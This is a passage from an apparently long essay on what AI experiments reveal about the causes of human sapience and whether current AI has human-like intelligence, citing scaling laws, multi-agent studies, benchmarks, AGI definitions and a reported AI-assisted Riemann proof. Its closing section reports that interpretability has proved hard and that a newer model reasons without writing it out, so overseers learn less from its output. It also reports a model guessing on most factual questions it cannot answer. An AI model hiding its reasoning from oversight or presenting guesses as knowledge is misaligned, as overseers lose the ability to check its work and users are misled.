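Even an accurate copy would not reveal the selection pressure behind sapience, because an adult brain contains no record of how many companions its ancestors had or what they ate. The mechanism would also remain unexplained at first, but researchers could study it in ways impossible with a living person. They could silence any group of neurons, restore it and repeat the test, as Shiu and colleagues did with the simulated fly. To test Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory, researchers could reduce how much information the copy can hold in mind and see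 whether it loses whole abilities or only becomes slower and less accurate.

A copy of an adult's brain would reveal less about development because it would already have learned to speak and reason. To find out which experiences a child needs, researchers would have to copy an infant's brain and the processes by which it grows, then give the copy something like a childhood.

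## Which proposed causes have been built into AI

AI builders have given some machines larger networks, rivals, teachers, bodies or human culture, and left each of these out of others. They did this for practical reasons, and most copy neither a brain nor evolution. But the results are the closest thing anyone has to experiments on the proposed causes of sapience.

If a machine has an ability without one of the proposed causes, machines don't need that cause to have the ability. If a machine gains the ability when builders add the cause, the cause is sufficient, but only in combination with what the machine already had. Neither result carries over easily to people, because machines resemble brains only loosely.

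A parameter is more like a synapse than a neuron, and a neuron's synapses only partly determine what the neuron does. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) points out that a neuron's behavior also depends on the shape of its branches and on the channels that carry electrical signals along them, because a branch can combine signals before they reach the rest of the cell.

Counts of parameters and synapses are no better guide to a model's abilities. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 language model from China, has 671 billion parameters. A human brain has perhaps 430 trillion synapses, over 600 times as many. If synapses throughout a mouse brain (about 450 cubic millimetres) are as dense as in the mapped piece of mouse cortex, the whole brain has roughly 240 billion, fewer than the model has parameters. By these counts the model falls between a mouse and a person, which is not a plausible ranking of its abilities.

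Training also differs from evolution. A network usually starts with random parameters, so training must supply much of what a child inherits as well as what it learns. Builders decide what to reward, so an ability can develop in a machine without helping anything survive.

### Larger networks

The best evidence about size comes from scaling laws, formulas that relate a network's errors to its size, its data or the computation used to train it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models and measured their loss, a number that is lower when a model gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a higher probability. With enough training text, they found

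loss = (8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> / *N*)<sup>0.076</sup>

where *N* is the number of parameters, leaving out those that convert tokens into numbers. Ten times as many parameters multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.076</sup>, or 0.84, which is a cut of about 16%. Doubling them cuts it by 5%.

For a network with a billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.38, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among 11 equally likely tokens. With ten billion parameters, the loss is 1.99, equivalent to about seven tokens. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

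The formula can't hold at every size, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore adds a floor below which the loss does not fall, and treats any such law as a local description whose slope can change between settings. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that researchers typically hold the architecture and training data constant when they compare models of different sizes, so a scaling law shows what size adds to a learner that already works.

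In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that builders had been making networks too large for the amount of text they used, and recommended about 20 tokens per parameter. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which took about the same amount of computation to train but had four times as many parameters and learned from only 300 billion tokens.

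Builders later found ways to improve a model without making it larger. In one of these, reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Models trained this way learned to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. DeepSeek-R1 is the same size as DeepSeek-V3, the model it came from, but does better on difficult reasoning problems.

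Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, show this on a small scale. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with three billion parameters on puzzles such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, where (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 is a solution. They rewarded only correct answers in the right format. Over 250 training steps, the model's accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, with no new parameters. The model had already learned a great deal from text, though, so reinforcement learning did not have to produce reasoning from nothing.

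Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who leads a Google research group on the foundations of intelligence, still considers size the main ingredient of general intelligence. He told MIT's Poggio Lab in 2026 that he had expected general intelligence to need some special structure, but that the transformer, the design behind most language models, has no "magic key". He thinks other designs would work much the same way if they were large enough, though less efficiently. He compares AI today to steam engines before physicists understood heat.

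Some researchers now use these results to explain the human brain. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite the success of larger artificial networks as one reason to think that the growth of the human brain greatly increased mental ability. *Brain-AI convergence* makes a similar suggestion based on the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, which holds that a larger network is more likely to contain, before training, a smaller network that happens to suit the task. Training then strengthens that smaller network, much as a growing brain keeps some synapses and removes weak ones.

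This reasonably supports the idea that size can matter, but it doesn't show that the human increase was large enough. People have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees. If that tripled the number of synapses, and if brains followed the 2020 formula, the loss would fall by only 8%. A small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in some ability, but the formula doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when. Barton and Barrett object more generally to treating brains as all-purpose computers whose power depends on the number of neurons, because that separates thinking from sensing and moving.

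*From generative AI to the brain* uses scaling laws to suggest a limit on brain size. The computation needed to train a network grows roughly with the square of its size, because a larger network needs more data and does more work on each piece. By the paper's reasoning, if a normal brain takes 15 years to train, one twice as large would take four times as long, or 60 years. But a brain with twice as many neurons can also do twice as much at once, so on the same assumptions it would need only 30 years. That would still be a serious disadvantage, and would help explain why a large brain goes with a long childhood.

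### Rivals and teachers

Nicholas Humphrey's idea that cleverer rivals make one another cleverer is easy to try in a simulation. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, had teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in a space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders gained a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. The agents got no reward for touching the objects, but each team's new strategy gave the other a new problem to solve.

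| Strategy | Games played before it appeared (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps in place far away | 110 million |
| Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter | 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

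Competition was therefore enough to produce tool use that nobody had rewarded directly, given the objects and a built-in ability to grab and lock them. It didn't produce much general intelligence. The researchers also tested the agents on other tasks, including remembering hidden objects, finding their way and building. On several tests they learned faster or did better than agents that had never played, but the differences were modest. The social brain hypothesis similarly doesn't easily explain how skill with rivals could turn into skill at everything else. But the networks had only 1.6 million parameters, so the experiment doesn't show what the same competition would do for a much larger learner.

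In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) gave their agents a teacher instead of rivals. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, gaining a point for each correct sphere and losing one for each mistake. Five spheres have 24 possible circular orders, and the correct one counts in either direction, so a random guess is right one time in 12. A programmed expert that knew the order was present for part of the time.

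The researchers measured how much an agent learned from the expert as

½ × (*F* − *S*) / *E* + ½ × (*H* − *S*) / *E*

where *E* is the expert's score and the other letters are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout (*F*), for the first half only (*H*) or not at all (*S*). An agent that can only follow gets 0.75, because it loses its way when the expert leaves. One that remembers the route gets 1, and one that doesn't need the expert gets 0.

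In a simple version of the task with four spheres, this measure rose to 0.75, approached 1 and then fell towards 0, while the agent's score kept rising. The agent had learned first to follow the expert, then to remember the order, and finally to work out the order by experiment. It eventually did the task more efficiently than the expert. Agents learned to avoid the spheres and scored nothing if they trained without an expert, had no memory, or were not trained to pay attention to the expert.

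The result is a working example of one claim of the cultural intelligence hypothesis, that learning from others can make an individual better at solving problems alone. It also shows that a teacher doesn't help a learner that can't remember or pay attention. But it doesn't show that the task required a teacher, because a better method of exploring might have found the order without one.

### Teams of language models

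More recent experiments test whether language models become more able when they work together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 260 set-ups, giving them the same tools, instructions and computing budget. The best team did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts of a question. The worst did 70% worse than a single agent at planning in a game, where each step depends on the one before. Teams generally stopped helping on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because coordination took up effort that could have gone into the task. This threshold is rough, as the paper's statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in performance.

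A team may also appear to benefit from discussion when it has only done more computation. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) cites an example from Choi and colleagues, who tested several models on several sets of questions. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five copies of a model that debated their answers were right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote among the five copies' original answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time. Across nine studies, teams were on average about four percentage points less accurate than a single model that could answer repeatedly or use a similar budget.

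Debate can make answers worse because agents also talk one another out of correct ones. Suppose that in each round 30% of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 20% of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. If 70% start out right, the share after one round is

0.70 + (0.30 × 0.30) − (0.70 × 0.20) = 0.65

With more rounds it approaches 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20), or 60%. A group that starts below 60% improves, while one that starts above it gets worse.

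Copies of one model that read the same question also have no new information to exchange, so they can help only by doing more work on what they already have. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, 2026) found that adding copies did not reliably improve results, and that a team needed a capable model to start with. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that, when both could write the same amount of reasoning, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require several linked facts. Variety seems to matter more than the number of agents. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two different agents did at least as well as 16 identical ones.

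This fits Henrich and Muthukrishna's account of a community as a collective brain, whose members have different experiences to share. But even a mixed team of language models is a poor test of whether social life produces intelligence, because every model learned from human writing before it joined. The experiments measure what conversation adds to models that are already trained, so they provide little evidence about how growing up in company affects a developing mind.

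Something like conversation may also help inside a single model. In the study with the arithmetic puzzles, Kim and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 often wrote its reasoning as if several people were arguing, with questions, objections and changes of approach, while DeepSeek-V3 did this much less. In a smaller model, they strengthened a pattern of activity associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", and the model's accuracy on the puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. They also trained small models on either dialogues or single-voiced reasoning before reinforcement learning. After 40 steps, the version of one model trained on dialogues was right about 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the version trained on single-voiced reasoning. A version with neither kind of training eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

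The dialogues therefore sped up learning but were not necessary for it. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay that builds on this study, describes the models as rediscovering that good reasoning is a social process. A simpler explanation is that the models were trained on many human arguments, and reinforcement learning favoured a useful style they could already produce. If so, the dialogues are partly a product of human culture.

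### Machines without bodies, and machines with them

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a word's meaning language models miss because they have never, for example, smelled a flower or picked one up. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,400 words on the same scales that people had used in earlier surveys. Some scales concerned emotion or how easy something is to picture. Others measured how much people experience something through each sense, or through movements of body parts such as the hands or torso.

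People don't agree perfectly on such ratings, so the researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no sign that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on scales unrelated to particular senses or movements, 4 of 24 on scales for the senses, and 2 of 20 on scales for movement. Models that had learned from pictures as well as text were closer to people on scales related to vision.

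Further training can also narrow this gap, without giving the model a body. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings. They then compared which words the model and people treated as similar in sensory and physical terms. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the model rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings alone raised its match with English speakers to 0.58, and training only on the senses also improved its ratings for movement. The model improved much less when the training material took the form of questions and answers instead of ratings.

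Such broad gains from a few thousand words suggest that the model already contained much of the relevant information but had not been using it in its ratings. The human ratings also carried information from people who have bodies. Neither study tested whether a model could physically interact with a flower, and rating accurately how much people use their hands to tie a shoelace is no evidence that a machine could tie one.

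Robots test this more directly, and their builders have often added the body last. They start with a network trained on text and pictures from the internet, then train it on recordings of robots at work until it can produce movements. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that a model of this kind, π0.5, could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not seen before. In the first stage of training, more than 97% of its examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework. Later that year the company let a newer model learn from its own attempts, which more than doubled the rate at which it completed some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso.

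Rodney Brooks expected machines to master movement before they could reason, as happened in evolution and happens in children. Language models instead learned to write and solve problems without ever moving. Brooks was right that reasoning alone does not produce physical skill, since robots need training on actions as well as words. But what a network learns from text and pictures evidently helps a robot to act, so a machine can learn about the world first and get a body afterwards.

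### Human culture in child-sized amounts

All the leading language models learn from human writing, which gives them an enormous amount of culture. Xu and colleagues estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3. Machines can do without human data in narrow fields. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself, and it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a world champion. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and no one has produced a broadly capable machine without human-made data.

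Children learn language from far fewer words than GPT-3 did. In the BabyLM challenge, which researchers started in 2023, entrants train language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly the most a child is likely to hear by the age of 13. A smaller category allows only 10 million. Many of the tests check whether the model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks".

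On some of these tests, the best entry in 2023 matched or beat a model trained on trillions of words. That entry had gone over its text many more times than any child could, so the organisers later limited the number of passes. In 2024, none of the entries that learned from both pictures and text beat the organisers' own models. The 2025 challenge added a category in which a small model could learn from a larger model's feedback. The best text-only entries that year improved on those of earlier years.

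These results suggest that a learner can pick up much of a language's grammar from a human amount of text without having a body or detailed built-in rules of grammar. They are much weaker evidence about sapience, because a model that passes tests of grammar may still be unable to plan a journey, explain a joke or invent a game, as a 13-year-old can.

Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video, about 1% of one Australian boy's waking hours, from a camera he wore on his head at intervals between the ages of six months and two years, together with what people said to him. The network learned to associate what was in view with the words spoken at the time. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the boy's own videos, it chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When the researchers shuffled the videos and speech so that they no longer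 matched, the network did little better than chance.

A fairly general learner can therefore pick up the meanings of some common nouns from a small part of one child's life. The network had no body, but its data came from a boy who did. He turned his head towards things that interested him, and adults talked about what he was looking at. The same words would be harder to learn from a camera fixed to a wall.

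Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* that culture alone gives a machine only part of what children have. They describe language models as "imitation engines" that pass on what people already know. They compared models with children on finding new uses for objects and discovering unfamiliar causes, and suggested that more text and pictures might not be enough for such innovation. Their comparison came before reinforcement learning had made much difference to language models. A model that learns from whether its answers are correct can find solutions that nobody has shown it, as the small model did with the arithmetic puzzles. That answers part of their objection, but a child exploring a new toy has neither the known goal nor the easy check that an arithmetic puzzle provides.

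### From machines to human ancestors

None of these machines is entirely independent of the causes that biologists propose. A language model has no body and didn't grow up in a group, but the people who wrote its training text had bodies and grew up in groups. It can describe how to crack a nut because people have cracked nuts and written about it. Its success shows that a machine doesn't need to repeat those experiences, but not that the knowledge could have existed if nobody had ever had them. For the same reason, a model trained on human writing can't show whether language came before abstract thought or depended on it.

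Building AI also cannot show why larger brains were an advantage despite the energy they used. An AI company can double the size of a network by buying more chips and electricity, whereas a human ancestor with a larger brain had to find more food every day. Even if a machine needed only size to become sapient, biologists would still have to find out whether the advantage of a larger brain came from making friends, finding food or learning from teachers.

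Simulations that start without human data address the evolutionary question more directly. Researchers could train the same learner in several worlds, one with rivals, one with hard-to-reach food and one with skilled neighbours to copy, and penalize it for every added unit of size. If only one of these worlds favoured large networks with broad abilities, the hypothesis it represents would deserve to be taken more seriously. The result would still show only what could have happened, because it would depend on how closely the simulated penalties and rewards resembled those our ancestors faced.

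## Whether current AI has recreated human-like intelligence

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 have produced mathematics that no person had managed, yet they do worse than people at some tasks that require judgement. Whether they have human-like general intelligence depends on how much those weaknesses matter. Some critics also doubt that machines deserve credit for abilities they learned from human writing.

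### A famous proof, long tasks and unfamiliar games

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …

The sum has a finite value only for some values of *s*, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to nearly all complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of ½, which would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread.

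On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI model, Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, two programs had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted it.

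The proof is correct, but people don't yet understand it well. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page working guide to it, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements and leaves their proofs to the Lean code.

Claude did not do this alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* article that describes months of repeated work guided by an expert. Alpöge recalls guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The *Quanta* article contrasts this work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

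METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures something closer to ordinary work. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds on half of the tasks. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks that take a person that long, and it may work for much more or less time than the person.

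The ARC-AGI-3 test leaves more for the model to work out. Its simple puzzle games come with no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and even the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

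Scores depend heavily on what the model retains between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. An adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning and compresses long histories. The more recent results in the table come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
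| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models, because every model plays under the same conditions. The adapted setup is arguably better for comparing models with people, because human players also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. But it measures the model together with the software around it.

### Where the systems fall short

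METR's newer tasks include some that are hard to score automatically. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links this pattern to reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer. A proof or a piece of software gives a clear result within minutes or hours, but a new research direction may take years to prove worthwhile. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

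Models also differ in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. In autumn 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest setting, guessed on 59% of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4%. Guessing is therefore avoidable in systems of this kind, but a model can be among the best at reasoning and still be poor at recognizing which questions it can't answer.

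Machines also need far more data than people. A model trained on ten trillion words is given about 100,000 times as many as a child hears by the age of 13. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the engineer Vakde calls learning from few examples the most important problem in AI. Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only about a thousand of the static puzzles in the first ARC test, and it solved 44% of the public evaluation set. A machine can evidently learn from little data in a narrow field, but this network could only solve ARC puzzles.

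A trained model can learn something new quickly, so comparing word counts alone exaggerates a child's advantage in learning. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, although it had first needed an enormous amount of data for training.

None of these tests measures physical skill in the real world. Robots can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, but a system that can describe how to change a tyre would need a suitable body and further training to do it. Whether a lack of physical skill counts against a system's intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined.

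### Definitions that give different verdicts

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide intelligence into ten equally weighted parts, based on a widely used theory of human mental abilities. These parts include reasoning, working memory, vision and the storage of new long-term memories. They leave out physical skill because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors.

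GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for storing new long-term memories. Neither could steadily learn from experience, as an employee does in a new job. Models have improved a great deal since, so the 57% is out of date. But a system that still scored zero for storing long-term memories could not get above 90%.

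The total also depends on how one combines the parts. A simple average lets a strength make up for a weakness, whereas *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence means being adequate in every area, since an extreme weakness in one usually impairs a person seriously. It varies an exponent *p* in a family of averages:

score = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + *s*<sub>2</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>10</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / 10)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

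where each *s* is the share of marks a system gets for one ability. With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With *p* = ½, its score falls to 49%, and as *p* approaches zero the score does too, because of the missing memory. The same test results can therefore make GPT-5 look more than halfway to AGI or nowhere near it.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a lower standard called "Minimal AGI", which a system meets if it can do the kinds of mental tasks that people can typically do, not exceptional ones such as writing a great symphony. In November 2026 Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that a system would meet this standard before 2028, which implies that none clearly had. A system that can prove theorems can still fail, for example because it can't learn a new job over several months, as an ordinary person can even without being able to follow a proof.

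In a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. They pointed out that no person is good at everything, so it would be unfair to demand this of a machine. In their view, general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth, but it doesn't require perfection, a human way of thinking or a body. Their evidence included a version of Turing's test in which people chatted with both a human and GPT-4.5, and took the model for the human 73% of the time.

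The comparison with individual people is reasonable but inconclusive, because people who lack a skill can usually acquire it, at least to a basic level, so lacking a skill is different from lacking the ability to learn. Passing for a person in a short chat also depends as much on style as on ability. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, is a prominent critic of claims that AGI has arrived. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive but says that success on ARC-AGI does not prove general intelligence. He expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and considers the main question to be how robust its abilities are.

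ARC Prize agrees that passing its test does not prove a system has artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and uses each new test to look for a remaining gap between human and AI abilities. Its next test, planned for early 2027, will cover inventing new ideas as well as applying known ones. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Puzzle scores do not show whether a system meets that definition (EconoTimes, 2026).

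In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used six approaches to defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on performance supported the claim. Those based on human mental abilities, efficient learning or graded levels of capability did not, economic definitions required evidence about jobs, and one approach did not allow a yes-or-no answer. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may have changed.

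The paper's more lasting point is that better AI will not necessarily end the dispute, because the definitions measure different things. This is true as long as systems remain much better at some tasks than others. But the definitions would agree about a system that could learn any job as quickly as a person and do it equally well, so the dispute matters most for systems like today's.

Current AI seems to have nearly, but not fully, recreated human-like general intelligence, judged by the range of tasks a system can learn and do. METR's judgement tasks are the clearest evidence of a shortfall. The case that AI has sapience is stronger, because sapience requires a cluster of abilities rather than a match on every task. Current systems use language, reason abstractly and plan over long tasks, and they have added to human mathematics. They have so far contributed least to the continuing chain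 of invention in which each generation chooses new problems and builds on the last, although this may be partly because they are so new.

### Whether the intelligence is borrowed

Some critics would not accept even a perfect test score as proof of human-like intelligence, because language models learned from the writing of people who were already sapient. They argue that such a model has copied the products of sapience without recreating what produced them, just as a student who learns calculus from a textbook has not repeated Newton's achievement.

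A student who learns from others is still sapient. People inherit language, numbers and methods of reasoning, and the cultural intelligence hypothesis holds that this inheritance is the main source of human intelligence. If borrowing disqualified a machine from having human-like intelligence, it would disqualify nearly everyone. But apes raised by people don't develop human-like intelligence, so exposure to human culture isn't enough by itself. The builders of current AI have evidently given it something that turns culture into ability.

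The claim that a machine only retrieves or rearranges what people wrote is hard to maintain for a system that helped to prove a statement nobody had been able to prove in 167 years, because no text contained the proof. The claim was a plausible account of early language models. OpenAI's systems have also solved other open problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old question about networks. ARC-AGI-3 provides similar evidence on a smaller scale, since a player has to discover each game's rules by acting.

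The Riemann proof still relied heavily on human work. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. But a human proof would too, and mathematicians do not usually call a proof borrowed because it uses earlier theorems. A better reason for caution is that Alpöge guided the work, so it is hard to say how much of the strategy came from Claude.

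A stronger version of the objection is that humanity as a whole did not inherit its culture from anyone, and people can still create parts of it from scratch. From the late 1970s, deaf children in Nicaragua who shared no sign language developed one when new schools brought them together, and later groups of children gave it a richer grammar. Nobody has shown that language models could do anything comparable without starting from human writing. The agents that learned to use tools by playing hide-and-seek began with no human examples, but they did not develop a language.

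This version of the objection shows that builders have not recreated the origin of sapience. It does not show that they have failed to recreate sapience itself, just as a child's reliance on parents does not show that the child cannot think. The objection therefore matters much more to someone who hopes AI will reveal how human intelligence began than to someone who wants to know what a machine can do.

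### The 1911 test

To test whether a machine can go far beyond the knowledge it is given, Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training one only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. Albert Einstein completed this theory, which explains gravity as an effect of matter curving space and time, in 1915.

The date is well chosen because most of what general relativity required was known, but nobody had put it together. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory could explain. Einstein's own 1911 prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight was only about half the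 value his finished theory gave.

A machine's answer would also be easy to check. In general relativity, Mercury's closest point moves by an additional angle on each orbit of

6π*GM* / (*c*<sup>2</sup>*a*(1 − *e*<sup>2</sup>))

where *G* is the strength of gravity, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *a* the average of Mercury's greatest and least distances from the Sun, and *e* how stretched the orbit is. The result is about 5.02 × 10<sup>−7</sup> radians. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 2.08 × 10<sup>−4</sup> radians, or 43 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). This matches the unexplained motion that astronomers had measured. A machine with only the old texts could make the comparison for itself and know that it was on to something.

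The test would be hard to run fairly. A single modern introduction to a reprinted book could reveal the answer. The experimenters know the theory, so they might phrase questions in a way that leads the machine towards it, or pick one good answer from thousands of bad ones. They would need to fix the questions and the scoring in advance. People had also written much less by 1911 than they have now, so a failure might show only that the machine had too little text to learn from.

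Passing the test would be impressive evidence that an AI can create new explanations, which Deutsch regards as the mark of a person. Failing would be weaker evidence that it lacks ordinary sapience, because the test requires an achievement so exceptional that almost every human would fail too.

The Riemann proof has already met one aim of Hassabis's test, with no risk that the answer had leaked into the training data. But Riemann had stated exactly what needed proving. Nobody had written down the equations of general relativity in 1911, so a machine taking the test would have to decide what kind of theory to look for. The test is therefore closer to METR's judgement tasks than to most of mathematics.

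### What the builders chose and what they understand

The argument from the unknown cause concerns machines that people build deliberately, so it matters whether current AI systems were built that way. Their builders aimed at general ability, as companies such as OpenAI have said for years. They chose how to train the network but not how the finished system would perform any task, and scaling laws did not predict which abilities would appear.

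OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's researchers were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, did badly at simple puzzle games. The model's score tripled when they let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history. With these settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official table had got past the first.

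GPT-6 Astra also devised part of its own method of playing. ARC Prize found that it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and recorded the positions of objects in a shorthand it had invented. Marcus had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models like these, and he sees the result as vindication. He also complains that little is known about how the system works, so outsiders can't tell whether its training specifically encouraged this method.

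People make something deliberately, in the ordinary sense, when they aim at a result and use a method they expect to produce it. Robert Bakewell, for example, deliberately bred better sheep without choosing their genes. By that standard, the builders of language models have been making intelligent machines deliberately, although they understood the learning process better than what it would produce. If builders had to plan each ability and the mechanism behind it, no machine that learns could count as deliberately made. The argument would then be true by definition but would not apply to most of modern AI.

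Researchers have tried to work out the mechanisms afterwards. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* starts from the admission that "nobody understands how large language models work", and compares them to the human brain. It describes a method called dictionary learning. At any moment, the activity in one part of a network is a long list of numbers, *x*. The method approximates it as a sum:

*x* ≈ *a*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + *a*<sub>3</sub>*d*<sub>3</sub> + …

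Each *d* is a fixed pattern from a large "dictionary", and each *a* is how strongly that pattern is present. Most of the *a*'s are zero. Researchers look at which texts make a pattern active, and some patterns correspond to recognisable ideas, such as screwdrivers or Paris. But a list of the ideas in a model doesn't explain how the model combines them to plan a proof.

The two leading groups in this field have since lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Google DeepMind's team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering during 2025 and now concentrates on problems where it can measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had aimed to break a network into understandable parts and explain how they work together to produce its behaviour. A complete account has proved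 difficult, and the team now prioritises work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Methods that translate a model's internal activity into text are more promising, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

The task may also be getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less from reading what it writes.

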